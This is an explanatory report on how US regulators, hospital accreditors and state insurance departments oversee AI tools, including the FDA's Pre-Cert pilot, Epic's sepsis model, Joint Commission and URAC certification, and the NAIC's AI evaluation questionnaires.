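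In its 2022 report, the FDA said that limits on its legal powers had hampered the test. It had to confine formal trials of the method to De Novo applications, which left few eligible devices. Each De Novo decision would also have created rules for every later device of the same type, including devices from companies outside the pilot. The FDA could not compel participants to provide extra information, and the information they volunteered was hard to compare.

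The company appraisals also had problems unrelated to the statute. The agency began them without fixed criteria, and the results were too vague to support regulatory decisions. Brief summaries of the appraisals raised more questions among reviewers than they answered. Staff gathered 250 possible performance measures, on matters such as complaints, defects and security. But a well-run company can still build a model that works badly on some patients, and staff concluded that a good company appraisal could not replace checks of clinical performance and cybersecurity across all moderate-risk devices.

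The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022, concluding that the approach "is not practical to implement under our current statutory and regulatory authorities". It asked for a new legal framework to supplement the one Congress had enacted in 1976. An industry commentator quoted in RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot* thought the agency had wanted to learn more about product quality than testing can show, and to ensure that companies had a culture of quality. The commentator added that the FDA evidently also wanted more authority to request data about products already on sale.

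### The sepsis model that bypassed review

The best-known failure of hospital AI in these years involved a product the FDA had not reviewed. Epic, the largest supplier of hospital record systems in the United States, offered a model that estimated a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals used it. Epic had developed the model on patient records but published little about its accuracy.

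In 2021 Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation of the model, meaning a test on patients whose records the developer had not used. The test covered 38,455 hospital stays at the university's medical centre in 2018 and 2019, and patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them. At the alert threshold the researchers studied, the model missed 1,709 of those cases, or 67 percent, although it raised alerts in 18 percent of all stays. Only about one in eight stays with an alert involved sepsis.

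The researchers also calculated how often the model gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than one without it. It did so 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing and the 76 to 83 percent that Epic had reported. The study covered one health system, and Epic replied that hospitals should tune the model before using it. That reply was reasonable, but it left each hospital to find out for itself whether the model worked.

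Epic supplied the model as a feature of its record system while the limits of the decision support exemption were unsettled. Congress had created the exemption in 2016, but the FDA issued only drafts of its interpretation until September 2022. A company could treat a sepsis score as exempt advice to a doctor and sell it without asking the FDA. The 2022 guidance listed software that detects sepsis and alerts staff as an example of a device, but by then the model had been in hospitals for years. The 2026 changes do not appear to reverse that classification, since time-critical software still fails the test for exemption.

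### Federal disclosure rules

The federal health department's office for health information technology, which is separate from the FDA, has tried to give hospitals the facts that Epic's customers lacked. It certifies electronic record systems. Certification is voluntary for developers, but most need it because Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, pays less to hospitals that do not use certified systems.

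A rule the office finalised in December 2023 required developers of certified systems to disclose 31 items of information about the predictive tools they supplied, starting on 1 January 2025. These included the tool's purpose, the data used to train it, how well it performed in external tests, and how the developer checked it for unfairness. The rule applied even to tools that the FDA did not regulate. But it did not set a minimum accuracy, and a developer whose tool had not been tested externally could disclose that and still sell it.

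In December 2025 the office proposed removing these disclosure requirements, often called the model card rules, as part of wider cuts to its certification criteria. Without them, a hospital would have to get the same information through its vendor contract. Small rural hospitals have little bargaining power to demand this, although large academic centres can insist on it.

### What happens to cleared devices

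*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI-enabled devices that had passed through the FDA to the agency's recall database and found that companies had recalled 60 of them, or 6.3 percent, in 182 separate events. About 43 percent of the events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 events. A software recall often means a correction rather than a withdrawal from sale, but 20 of the recalls had remained open for more than three years.

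The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation, after adjusting for specialty, period of clearance and type of manufacturer. The odds were 5.9 times as high for publicly traded companies' products. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push such companies to launch early. Larger sales could also matter, since someone is more likely to notice a fault in a product that more hospitals use.

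The link between missing evidence and recalls looks weaker in a later study. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices up to August 2024, by which time companies had recalled 43 of them.

| Public information on a clinical study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Study reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
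| No study | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Much of the difference in these raw figures shrank once the researchers allowed for other features of the devices. The hazard of recall, roughly the rate at which recalls occur over time, was 1.39 times as high where information was missing. The plausible range ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are also compatible with no difference. The association was much clearer for devices that combined software with hardware, which had a hazard 4.45 times that of standalone software. Some of these recalls may have concerned a scanner's electrical or mechanical parts and not its AI.

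Recalls also don't show whether a working device helps anyone. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They linked only 34 devices to registered trials. Most of those trials measured diagnostic accuracy, and three had a main measure that mattered directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or the ability to carry out daily activities.

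The true number of trials is probably higher, because the count relied on registration links in the FDA's summaries and would have missed trials that the summaries left out. Not every device needs a trial that measures survival. Software that removes noise from a scan can reasonably be judged on image quality. But evidence of accuracy isn't enough for a tool that claims to find disease earlier, because an extra finding can lead to useful treatment or to needless tests.

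### Staff and leadership since 2025

The FDA's advantage over state regulators depends on its staff, which the Trump administration has cut. In February 2025 the administration dismissed recently hired employees, including some who reviewed medical devices, and within days asked many of the reviewers to return. In March the health department announced that the FDA would lose about 3,500 full-time staff, though it said the cuts would spare reviewers and inspectors. The agency's leadership has also changed since Commissioner Marty Makary announced the January 2026 guidance, and by August Kyle Diamantas was acting commissioner (FDA, 2026).

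Any effect of the job cuts on AI devices is hard to detect in the public figures. Authorisations rose by more than 40 percent in 2025. The FDA did not update its AI device list from September 2024 to July 2025, but Lenz (2025), in *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*, thought this was unrelated to the job cuts because the gap began before them. The number of authorisations measures output and is weak evidence of how closely reviewers read each file. The effects of losing specialists who write policy or follow up on problems after sale might take years to appear.

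### Generative AI and the argument over lighter review

By September 2026, the FDA had not authorised any device based on generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. Such a product can give different answers to the same question, and there are too many possible questions to test them all. MedTech Dive reports that many companies are keeping to administrative tools and other uses that device rules do not cover while they wait for the FDA to explain what it will require.

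On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper with 26 questions. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes its main ideas. The FDA would rate risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. It might then assess the software somewhat as medical schools and boards assess doctors, with standard tests followed by supervised work on real or simulated cases. Developers of the underlying general-purpose models could give the FDA confidential files about those models, so device companies would not have to obtain their suppliers' secrets.

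The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty about a product before it is sold in return for closer monitoring afterwards. It has begun testing a version of this approach in a pilot called TEMPO, which lets companies collect data from real use without first obtaining authorisation. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone through an AI voice agent. Lenz notes that the FDA has suggested similar arrangements before but has been reluctant to adopt them. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* leaves open whether the agency has the legal power to take this approach, which was the problem that ended Pre-Cert.

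People who favour lighter review argue that patients can be harmed when a useful tool arrives two years late, and that a small company may run out of money while it waits. Gonzalez and Newberger, who criticise parts of the January changes, agree that the FDA has at times been too conservative about low-risk software. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that badly calibrated rules could discourage investment and send it abroad. Supporters can also point out that companies have recalled only about one AI device in twenty, and that most decision support goes to a doctor rather than directly to the patient.

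The doctor is a weaker safeguard than this suggests. People tend to accept a computer's suggestion, especially when they are busy, and the FDA considers this automation bias when it decides whether software is exempt. The recall figures also help little in deciding what to exempt, because they describe products that the FDA reviewed. Nobody keeps a comparable record for exempt software, and the Epic case came to light only because a university had the data and staff to run its own test. On this evidence, the argument for lighter review is strongest where a doctor has time to check the answer and a mistake is easy to reverse. It is much weaker for urgent predictions, or where the developer has published no outside test.

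The FDA had received more than 500 comments on the discussion paper when RAPS's *GenAI* summarised the competing advice. AI is among the agency's priorities for guidance in the 2027 fiscal year, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

### What is left to states and hospitals

States have limited power to add their own safeguards. The 1976 device law bars them from imposing safety or effectiveness requirements on a medical device that differ from or add to the FDA's, although courts have read this bar more narrowly for devices cleared through the 510(k) route. The bar covers only devices, so states seem to have more freedom over software that Congress has excluded from the definition of a device. States can also regulate the doctors and insurers who use the software, whether or not it counts as a device. The line between regulating a product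 and regulating medical practice matters for Utah's trial of AI prescribing.

Hospitals decide which tools to buy, where to use them and when to switch them off. They are also the first to see a model's performance deteriorate as patients, equipment or record-keeping change. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should make sure their products keep working but that this is "not always happening". Academic medical centres do much of their own testing, while hospitals without data scientists often rely on what the vendor tells them. If the FDA accepts less evidence before a tool is sold in exchange for monitoring afterwards, much of the data will have to come from hospitals, including those without data scientists.

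## Hospital accreditation and AI

Accreditors are better placed than the FDA to see how hospitals use AI, because they already send surveyors onto wards to read records, question staff and follow patients through their care. The largest accreditor, the Joint Commission, published its first guidance on AI in 2025 and began certifying hospitals' use of AI in 2026.

### How accreditation gets its force

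Medicare pays only those hospitals that meet federal standards, called conditions of participation, on matters such as nursing, infection control and fire safety. To show that it meets them, a hospital can be inspected by state surveyors acting for the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare. Or it can hire a private accreditor that CMS has approved, and CMS will accept the accreditor's finding in place of the state inspection. This arrangement, known as deemed status, dates from the 1965 law that created Medicare. One accreditor, the Joint Commission, had a guaranteed place in it until a 2008 law required it to apply for approval like its competitors.

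Hospitals pay nothing for a state inspection, but an accredited hospital pays its accreditor annual fees and a charge for the survey. The accreditor's income therefore comes from the organisations it judges, and an unhappy hospital can move to a rival. Surveyors arrive unannounced at least once every three years. Since January 2026, hospitals have also been able to choose what the Joint Commission (2025) calls Continuous Engagement, which involves more contact between surveys.

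When a hospital loses its accreditation, the state agency takes over inspections. Medicare payments continue at first, but CMS can stop them if serious failings remain. Few hospitals could last long without Medicare, so this threat is powerful. It is also hard to carry out, because closing the only hospital in a county would hurt the patients the rules protect. Some states and private insurers also rely on accreditation.

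The Joint Commission's work on AI is not binding, so a hospital can ignore all of it and keep both its accreditation and its Medicare payments. Surveyors could still raise concerns about a badly performing AI tool under the general conditions, which require hospitals to track errors and the quality of care, but they would first have to realise that software had contributed to the problem.

### The guidance of September 2025

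The Joint Commission wrote its guidance with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit that clinicians founded and whose members include health systems, patient groups and technology companies. When the two announced their partnership in June 2025, the Joint Commission (2025) spoke of spreading good practice to over 80 percent of the country's health care organisations and programmes. Joint Commission and CHAI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* covers software for scheduling and billing as well as diagnosis and treatment. It has seven elements:

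1. Governance. A formal structure oversees AI, under someone with technical expertise, and the hospital's board receives regular updates on how staff use AI and with what results.
2. Privacy and transparency. The hospital tells patients when AI directly affects their care, "when appropriate", and obtains consent where relevant.
3. Data security. The hospital encrypts patient data and limits access to it. Its contracts should restrict what vendors may do with the data, forbid them to re-identify patients and give the hospital a right to audit them.
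4. Quality monitoring. Before buying, the hospital asks how the vendor tested the tool and whether the vendor will validate it on a sample that resembles the hospital's own patients. After installation, it checks tools that drive clinical decisions more often than administrative ones.
5. Voluntary, blinded reporting. The hospital reports AI-related safety events in confidence to an independent organisation, which shares the lessons without naming the hospital.
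6. Risk and bias. The hospital finds out whether the training data were representative and whether anyone has tested the tool on the populations it serves.
7. Education and training. Staff learn what each tool is for, where its limits lie and where to find the hospital's policies.

The fourth and sixth elements address the lack of local testing that Epic's sepsis model exposed. But the guidance sets no minimum accuracy and no deadline for testing, and it lets hospitals have the vendor monitor its own product.

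The fifth element is voluntary reporting, which Joint Commission and CHAI present partly as a way to avoid new regulation that might hold back innovation. Hospitals must already report deaths and serious injuries linked to medical devices, but that duty does not cover software outside the legal definition of a device. For such software, a confidential report may warn other hospitals while leaving regulators and patients unaware of where the problem occurred. In August 2026, ECRI, a patient-safety non-profit, opened one channel for these reports by extending its reporting network to AI errors (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*).

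### Certification, and URAC's alternative

When the guidance appeared, CHAI (2025) said that workshops would come next, then detailed playbooks, then a voluntary certification based on them. The playbooks and the certification came out days apart in June 2026. More than 100 health care organisations helped to develop the playbooks, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. The eight parts of the playbooks add subjects such as managing outside suppliers and overseeing a tool from purchase to retirement. The certification standards fall under five headings. Neither the playbooks nor the standards have a separate heading for safety reporting, which was its own element in the 2025 guidance.

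Certification covers the organisation, not any AI product. *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* (Fierce Healthcare) reports that applicants do not need the Joint Commission's ordinary accreditation. Hackensack Meridian Health, a New Jersey health system, was the first to earn the certificate, about two months after the launch. *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission’s responsible health AI certification* (Hughes, 2026) reports that it had been refining its AI governance for years. Systems like that have the least to change, so whether small hospitals apply will be a harder test of the programme. In an interview for *Can certification help solve healthcare’s AI governance gap?* (Olsen, 2026), the Joint Commission's leaders say they designed it for rural clinics too.

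URAC, a non-profit founded in 1990 that accredits insurers, pharmacies, telehealth companies and others, has a broader scheme. It reviews companies that develop health AI as well as organisations that use it.

| | Joint Commission certification | URAC accreditation |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Health care organisations | Users of health AI, including insurers, and developers |
| What reviewers examine | Governance; data management; risk and bias; monitoring; transparency and training | For users, local testing, staff training and disclosure. For developers, training data, testing before release, and how they handle declining accuracy |
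| What it does not certify | Individual AI products | Legal compliance, or the safety and effectiveness of AI systems |
| First awards | Hackensack Meridian Health, August 2026 | Guidehealth, RediMinds and SandsRx, August 2026 |

URAC's standards for users call for testing "in User Setting" and a check that the tool suits the local population, URAC's president, Shawn Griffin, told a meeting of state insurance legislators (Griffin, 2026, *URAC Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare (AIHC) Accreditation*). He told Fierce Healthcare (*URAC starts AI accreditation for users and developers of health AI*) that a community health centre would not need the same protocols as a large academic hospital, but would need a plan for vetting its tools, monitoring them and acting on what it found. An independent board reviews each application without knowing the applicant's name. Griffin also said that URAC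 saw no need for the accreditation scheme until President Trump rescinded the Biden administration's executive order on AI.

In Griffin's slides, URAC told the legislators that accreditation helps hospitals show that their AI tools are "safe, ethical and effective". On its page for applicants, however, URAC warns that accreditation "does not certify legal/regulatory compliance or AI system safety/effectiveness". The second description is the accurate one, and a legislator considering accreditation as a substitute for state inspection would need to know it. *URAC Awards First Health Care Artificial Intelligence Accreditations* (Pennic 2026) names the first three recipients, all companies that sought the review voluntarily.

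### How many hospitals test their models

The best figures on testing come from the American Hospital Association's annual survey, in which hospitals report what share of their predictive models they have evaluated on data from their own hospital or health system. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues analysed the answers for the federal health technology office in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (2025). In 2024, 82 percent of hospitals that used predictive AI had tested at least some of their models for accuracy, and 74 percent had tested at least some for bias.

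Fewer had tested all or most of them for accuracy (71 percent, up from 63 percent in 2023) or bias (57 percent, up from 44 percent). The breakdown by hospital type appears to use this stricter measure, since its figures average out to roughly the same totals.

| Hospitals using predictive AI, 2024 | Tested for accuracy | Tested for bias | Monitored after installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 71% | 57% | 58% |
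| Part of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| 400 beds or more | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Under 100 beds | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| Urban | 75% | 61% | 62% |
| Rural | 60% | 50% | 51% |

Belonging to a system matters far more than size. A small hospital in a large system can presumably use the system's data team, while an independent hospital has to find its own. The gap widened between 2023 and 2024, as the share of hospitals testing for accuracy rose from 66 to 76 percent in systems and fell from 44 to 41 percent among independents. Researchers at the University of Minnesota, using the 2023 survey, also found more testing at hospitals with more money and technical expertise, and less at those that relied on outside developers.

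These figures probably overstate how well hospitals test their models. About half of the hospitals invited replied, and the analysts weighted the answers to allow for this but could not check them. A hospital that ran one quick comparison counts the same as one that repeated Michigan's study of the sepsis model. Fifteen percent did not know whether anyone had tested their models for accuracy, and 21 percent did not know whether anyone had tested them for bias, even though the survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's technology.

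The task is growing quickly. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found from the 2025 survey that 77 percent of hospitals used generative AI, up from 32 percent a year earlier, and 69 percent used predictive AI. The most common generative use, at 73 percent of hospitals, was software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Richwine and colleagues did not measure testing, so the latest figures on evaluation are still those from 2024, which cover only predictive models.

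Small, remote hospitals that Medicare classes as critical access hospitals were 8 percentage points less likely than other hospitals to use predictive AI, after adjustment for size, finances and other characteristics. The gap for generative AI was about 3 points and could have been due to chance. Generative AI tools that write notes and messages are therefore reaching hospitals that, in 2024, were less likely than others to test the models they already had.

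### Whether accreditation improves care

There is no evidence yet on whether AI certification makes patients safer, because the first certificates are four months old. The much longer record of ordinary hospital accreditation is not very encouraging.

Lam, Figueroa and colleagues (2018), in the BMJ, compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that state agencies had inspected, using the records of more than 4 million Medicare patients. Among patients with common medical conditions, 10.2 percent died within 30 days at accredited hospitals and 10.6 percent at state-inspected ones, a difference that was not statistically significant by the threshold the researchers had set in advance. Death rates after surgery were the same, at 2.4 percent. Readmissions for medical conditions were slightly lower at accredited hospitals, 22.4 percent against 23.2 percent, but patients rated their experience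 slightly higher at state-inspected ones. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did no better than those accredited by other organizations.

The study cannot show what would happen without inspections, because every hospital in it faced some form of inspection. A second study, by Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017), offers some indirect evidence. It found that 7.03 percent of patients admitted during the weeks of unannounced Joint Commission visits died within 30 days, compared with 7.21 percent of those admitted in the weeks before and after. The effect was small and faded when the surveyors left. Staff seem to take more care when someone is watching, which is a reason to value surveys but also to doubt that one every three years is enough, especially for an AI tool that the vendor may update several times a year.

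The government has also checked the accreditors' work by sending state inspectors into recently accredited hospitals. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed 500 such checks from 2000 to 2002. State inspectors found serious deficiencies at 157 hospitals, and the Joint Commission had missed them at 123 of those, or 78 percent. Many of the deficiencies concerned fire safety and the condition of buildings. Some may have arisen after the Joint Commission's visit, and it overhauled its process in 2004. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2017 that about 350 accredited hospitals had violated Medicare's requirements in 2014, and that the Joint Commission had withdrawn accreditation from fewer than 1 percent of them. In 2024 CMS proposed limits on the consulting that accreditors sell to the hospitals they accredit.

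Accreditation surveyors can spot a blocked fire exit much more easily than a model that has become less accurate for older patients. Most surveyors are clinicians and administrators, who can confirm that a hospital has an AI committee and a written policy. To judge whether the hospital tested its AI well, they would need to read the test results and recognize a poor one.

### Who writes the standards

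Hospitals and technology companies helped write the rules that hospitals will use to judge themselves and their suppliers. Some critics conclude that the rules will be too weak, because those who must follow them have a say in the wording. Others conclude that the rules will favour large companies, which can afford the paperwork, over start-ups.

In October 2025 Jim O'Neill, then deputy health secretary, told Politico that the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) did not speak for the government, and health officials likened the coalition to a cartel that could hold back new companies. House Republicans had raised a related concern in 2024 about CHAI's plan for laboratories to test AI products, because some of the laboratories would belong to members with their own AI businesses. Google and Microsoft were among the coalition's early members.

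CHAI replies that it is not a regulator and that anyone can join. It says it has nearly 3,000 member organisations, including start-ups and patient groups, and that it seeks consensus. Certification also applies to hospitals, not products, so it cannot keep a start-up's tool off the market. But open membership does not give every member equal influence, and a hospital preparing for certification may find it easier to buy from a supplier with extensive test results. Large suppliers already have an advantage. In 2025, 74 percent of hospitals using predictive AI had models from the company that supplies their patient records system.

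The documents better support the charge of weakness, given their stated reason for making reporting voluntary and their lack of any minimum performance standard. URAC drew its advisers from a similar mix of insurers, hospitals, pharmacies and technology companies, so the same doubt applies to it. Industry's role in ordinary accreditation matters less because CMS sets the conditions every accreditor must enforce and can send its own inspectors to check. CMS has set no comparable conditions for hospital AI, and there is no federal minimum beneath the voluntary standards.

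## State insurance departments and insurers' AI

Unlike a hospital accreditor, a state insurance department has the legal power to refuse a company a licence, reject its prices, demand its internal files and fine it. Insurers now use AI to set premiums, choose customers, look for fraud and sort claims, so departments already have authority over many of the decisions that AI influences. Since 2023, departments have been working out what to ask insurers about their AI.

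### Powers that departments already hold

In 1944 the Supreme Court ruled that selling insurance across state lines was interstate commerce, which opened the business to federal regulation. A year later, Congress returned most insurance regulation to the states in the McCarran-Ferguson Act. Under that act, a federal statute does not displace state insurance law unless it specifically concerns insurance. States are therefore better protected against preemption in insurance than in most areas of AI policy, although Congress could still pass an AI law that specifically covers insurers.

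Departments rely mainly on three tools:

- Licences. An insurer generally needs one from every state where it sells policies, and the state can suspend or revoke it.
- Rate filings. Insurers send the department their prices, and the rules behind them, for car, home and many health policies. Some states must approve the prices before use, while others review them afterwards.
- Examinations. The insurer's home state inspects its finances at least every five years. Any state where it does business can also carry out a market conduct examination, which looks at how the company treats its customers.

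State laws generally forbid insurance rates that are excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. Unfair discrimination has traditionally meant charging different prices to customers who present the same risk. A higher price for a group that costs more to insure is usually fair in this sense, even if the group is poorer or mostly of one race.

A model that helps price car insurance usually appears in a rate filing, where the insurance department's actuaries can question it. Models that flag suspicious claims are not usually in these filings, so the department may learn of them only from an examination or a complaint. Examinations are therefore the main way for departments to review much of insurers' newer AI. They also ease the kind of funding shortage that limits attorneys general, because the insurer usually pays for its own examination, including any outside specialists the department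 hires.

### How the states pool their work

Few departments could afford experts in every kind of model. They share some experts through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), a private non-profit founded in 1871 and run by the chief insurance regulators of the states, the District of Columbia and five territories. Its staff write examination handbooks, train regulators and run the system through which most insurers file their rates. They also review complicated pricing models for departments that ask, but each department still makes its own decision on the insurer's filing.

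The NAIC cannot make law. Commissioners vote on model laws and bulletins, and each state then adopts, amends or ignores them. For example, the NAIC approved a model law on data security in 2017. By April 2026, 28 jurisdictions had passed versions of that law's rules on reporting cyberattacks, according to the minutes in NAIC's *Innovation, Cybersecurity, and Technology (H) Committee* (2026). The versions differ enough that the NAIC has proposed a single reporting form to cover them all.

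The NAIC has more leverage through its programme for accrediting state insurance departments. Every five years, outside reviewers compare a department's laws, staff and examination methods with the NAIC's standards. Other states rely on an accredited department's financial examinations instead of repeating them. If a department lost its accreditation, insurers based in that state could face duplicate examinations, so they have a reason to want a competent regulator.

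But accreditation concerns an insurer's solvency, meaning its ability to pay claims, and not its treatment of customers. A department can stay accredited without adopting any of the NAIC's AI guidance or hiring anyone who can test a model. Solvency supervision has critics too. Insurance Journal's *Insurance Regulators Defend State-Led Model in Reply to Warren* (2026) reports that the NAIC defended its oversight of insurers' private credit investments after questions from Senator Elizabeth Warren.

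### The 2023 bulletin

The NAIC adopted its model bulletin on insurers' use of AI on 4 December 2023. In it, the NAIC reminds insurers that decisions made with AI must comply with the same laws as other decisions, including laws on unfair trade practices and claims settlement. Under the bulletin, each insurer should keep a written programme for the responsible use of AI, with stricter controls where a mistake could do more harm. The programme should name the people responsible, describe how the insurer tests its models, and cover data and models from outside suppliers.

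A bulletin sets out how a department interprets existing law and does not create new offences, so a department could fine an insurer over a badly governed model only if it showed that the insurer broke an underlying statute. The bulletin also encourages testing for errors and bias but does not set a method or a pass mark.

By early 2026, 23 states and Washington, D.C., had adopted the bulletin, according to Mills's *NAIC AI Systems Tool Enters 12-State Pilot in 2026* (2026). Several large states that had not adopted it, including New York and California, had issued their own guidance.

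The bulletin lists records that a department may request, but it gives examiners no common procedure for reviewing them. The NAIC began drafting one in 2025, called the AI Systems Evaluation Tool. It became the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement in summer 2026 (NAIC, *Meeting Summary Report*, 2026).

### From a list of models to one model

The supplement is a set of optional questionnaires, called exhibits, that examiners can add to their existing procedures. Its fifth version appears in the meeting papers of the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026), the committee that drafted it.

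| Exhibit | Subject | What the insurer provides |
|---|---|---|
| A | Extent of AI use | Counts of AI systems and models in each part of the business, and an inventory of models with the insurer's own risk ratings |
| B | Governance | Its AI programme, the board's role, how it tests models and oversees vendors, and how it tracks complaints |
| C | High-risk models | For each model: its version, purpose, developer and limits, how and when the insurer last tested it, and any regulatory action over its use |
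| D | Data | The source and use of each type of data, from a list of 24 that includes aerial images, criminal convictions, education, social media and voice analysis |

In Exhibit A, the insurer sorts its models into generative or agentic AI, generalised linear models, and everything else. Agentic AI can carry out a series of steps without a person directing each one. A generalised linear model is a statistical formula that combines the effects of factors such as age and location. Insurers have used such formulas to price policies for decades.

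Suppose a department is examining how a car insurer settles claims. The examiner sends only the claims part of Exhibit A, and the insurer reports six AI systems, two of them installed in the past year. The insurer's inventory lists each model's purpose, effects on customers and the company's finances, and inherent risk (the risk before any controls). One model assigns claims to staff. Another, which the insurer rates high-risk, estimates repair costs from photographs and proposes a settlement.

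The examiner chooses the repair model. The answers to Exhibit B show whether an employee reviews the model's offers and how the insurer finds errors. In Exhibit C, the insurer has to state who built the model, whether the insurer can modify it and when the insurer last tested it. Exhibit D would show whether the model uses information about the customer's neighbourhood as well as the photographs. The examiner could then use ordinary examination powers to pull a sample of claims and compare the offers with the final repair bills.

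This method depends heavily on the insurer's judgement. The insurer sets the criteria for a high-risk model, and the department may let it decide how large a financial effect must be to count. An examiner can ask for the reasoning behind both, but needs some expertise to challenge it.

The definitions also leave a gap. A model counts as having a direct effect on consumers if it makes a decision or recommends one to a person. Software that only supplies information is classed separately as support. A tool that summarises a claim file for an adjuster would seem to count as support, though it could cost a customer money by leaving out a doctor's letter. The insurer would still include the tool in its total of AI systems, so a careful examiner could ask about it.

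### The twelve-state pilot

Twelve states began testing the questionnaires in March 2026: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. Their regulators met almost weekly to compare experiences. In December 2025 Iowa's commissioner had said ten insurers were set to take part (Hilton, *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*). States generally approached insurers based within their borders (Bressler, *Technological Advancements Are Top of Mind at the NAIC*, 2026).

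Some departments used the questionnaires in market conduct or financial examinations they had already planned. Others sent them outside an examination, and every state could alter the questions. This flexibility probably made it easier for states to join, but it also makes their results harder to compare, because an insurer under examination may answer differently from one replying to a one-off survey.

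The working group revised the draft as comments arrived from states and companies. The staff's list of changes in the NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* indicates where the earlier version had caused trouble. That version used "system" and "model" loosely, so the new one defines both and specifies which to count. The new version also states outright several requests that had only been implied, most notably the one for a full inventory of models.

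The staff also added questions about whether the insurer can explain a model's decisions and how it oversees models built by vendors. Insurers must now cite the document and page that support each answer on the governance checklist, so an examiner can verify the answer without searching through hundreds of pages.

Florida's representative told the working group in August that close collaboration between the states had made the pilot effective. The minutes of that meeting describe how the states used the questionnaires but do not mention any problem that examiners found in an insurer's model, so it is hard to tell whether the pilot has improved supervision or mainly the questionnaires themselves.

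States were to finish by the end of September, though the NAIC acknowledged that some might not. It planned a 30-day comment period on version five, 14 days on version six, and a vote on version seven at its autumn meeting in Dallas. The NAIC (2026) scheduled the working group to meet there on 16 November. Adoption was still unconfirmed in early December. Even if the supplement was adopted, each department would decide whether and how to use it.

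### What insurers object to

Trade groups heavily criticised the project before the pilot began, citing the work involved, the confidentiality of the information insurers hand over and the range of software covered.

An insurer that operates nationally could receive similar questions from dozens of departments. The draft allows a company to point to answers it has already given another state, which the new department may accept if they are still current. A company can also offer its existing inventory in place of Exhibit A. Insurers in the pilot often received several exhibits at once because the states were testing the whole document, and the NAIC expects later requests to be narrower. These changes address much of the duplication. The complaint is weaker when applied to the inventory itself, since a company that can't list its models probably isn't controlling them well.

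Insurers regard the details of their models as trade secrets. Under the draft, a department keeps the answers confidential as far as its state's law allows, and it should cite the relevant protections when it requests information. State laws vary, but material gathered during a formal examination usually has strong protection. Protection may be less certain for answers to the separate questionnaires that some pilot states sent.

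Insurers also have reason to ask how securely regulators store their data. The NAIC had a cybersecurity incident in summer 2026. People then raised concerns about the portal it was planning for insurers to report cyberattacks, and the chair of the responsible committee asked for a security review of the project. The portal is separate from the AI supplement, but both depend on companies trusting regulators with sensitive information.

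The dispute over scope is largely about whether to count generalised linear models as AI. Counting them brings in pricing methods that departments have reviewed for years, and could make a few new systems hard to pick out from a long list of familiar formulas. Regulators reply that an old technique can still discriminate unfairly or rest on bad data. The fifth draft includes these models but counts them separately, so an examiner can decide after Exhibit A not to examine them further. That seems a reasonable compromise, because if the NAIC had excluded them, an insurer could have avoided questions about a pricing model by choosing a simpler method.

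### Vendors that no department licenses

Insurers buy many of their models and much of their data. A home insurer may get roof scores from a company that analyses aerial photographs, while a car insurer may buy a risk score based on credit records. The department can ask the insurer about these products, but the insurer may not know how they work, and its contract with the vendor may give it no right to test them. Many states license the organisations that pool insurers' loss data and calculate expected claim costs, but most other vendors need no insurance licence.

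Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, an agency that rates insurers' financial strength, told the working group in August that an insurer needs to understand how the systems it buys behave, and be able to test them, intervene and replace them. He said that a vendor can change a system's behaviour through an update. He also said that if many insurers rely on the same vendor, one fault can affect them all, though each insurer sees only its own part. Examiners who look at twenty insurers separately could miss this unless somebody compared the vendors' names.

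Another NAIC group has drafted a framework under which vendors would register with regulators. It covers data and models used for pricing and underwriting (deciding whom to insure and on what terms) in property and casualty insurance, which includes home and car policies. Registration would let departments go directly to the company that built the model.

Interested parties sent the group 11 letters on the draft. Some objected that vendors would have to certify compliance they do not control. The objection has some merit, because an insurer may use a vendor's sound score unlawfully. Limiting the declaration to how the vendor built and tested its product might avoid the problem.

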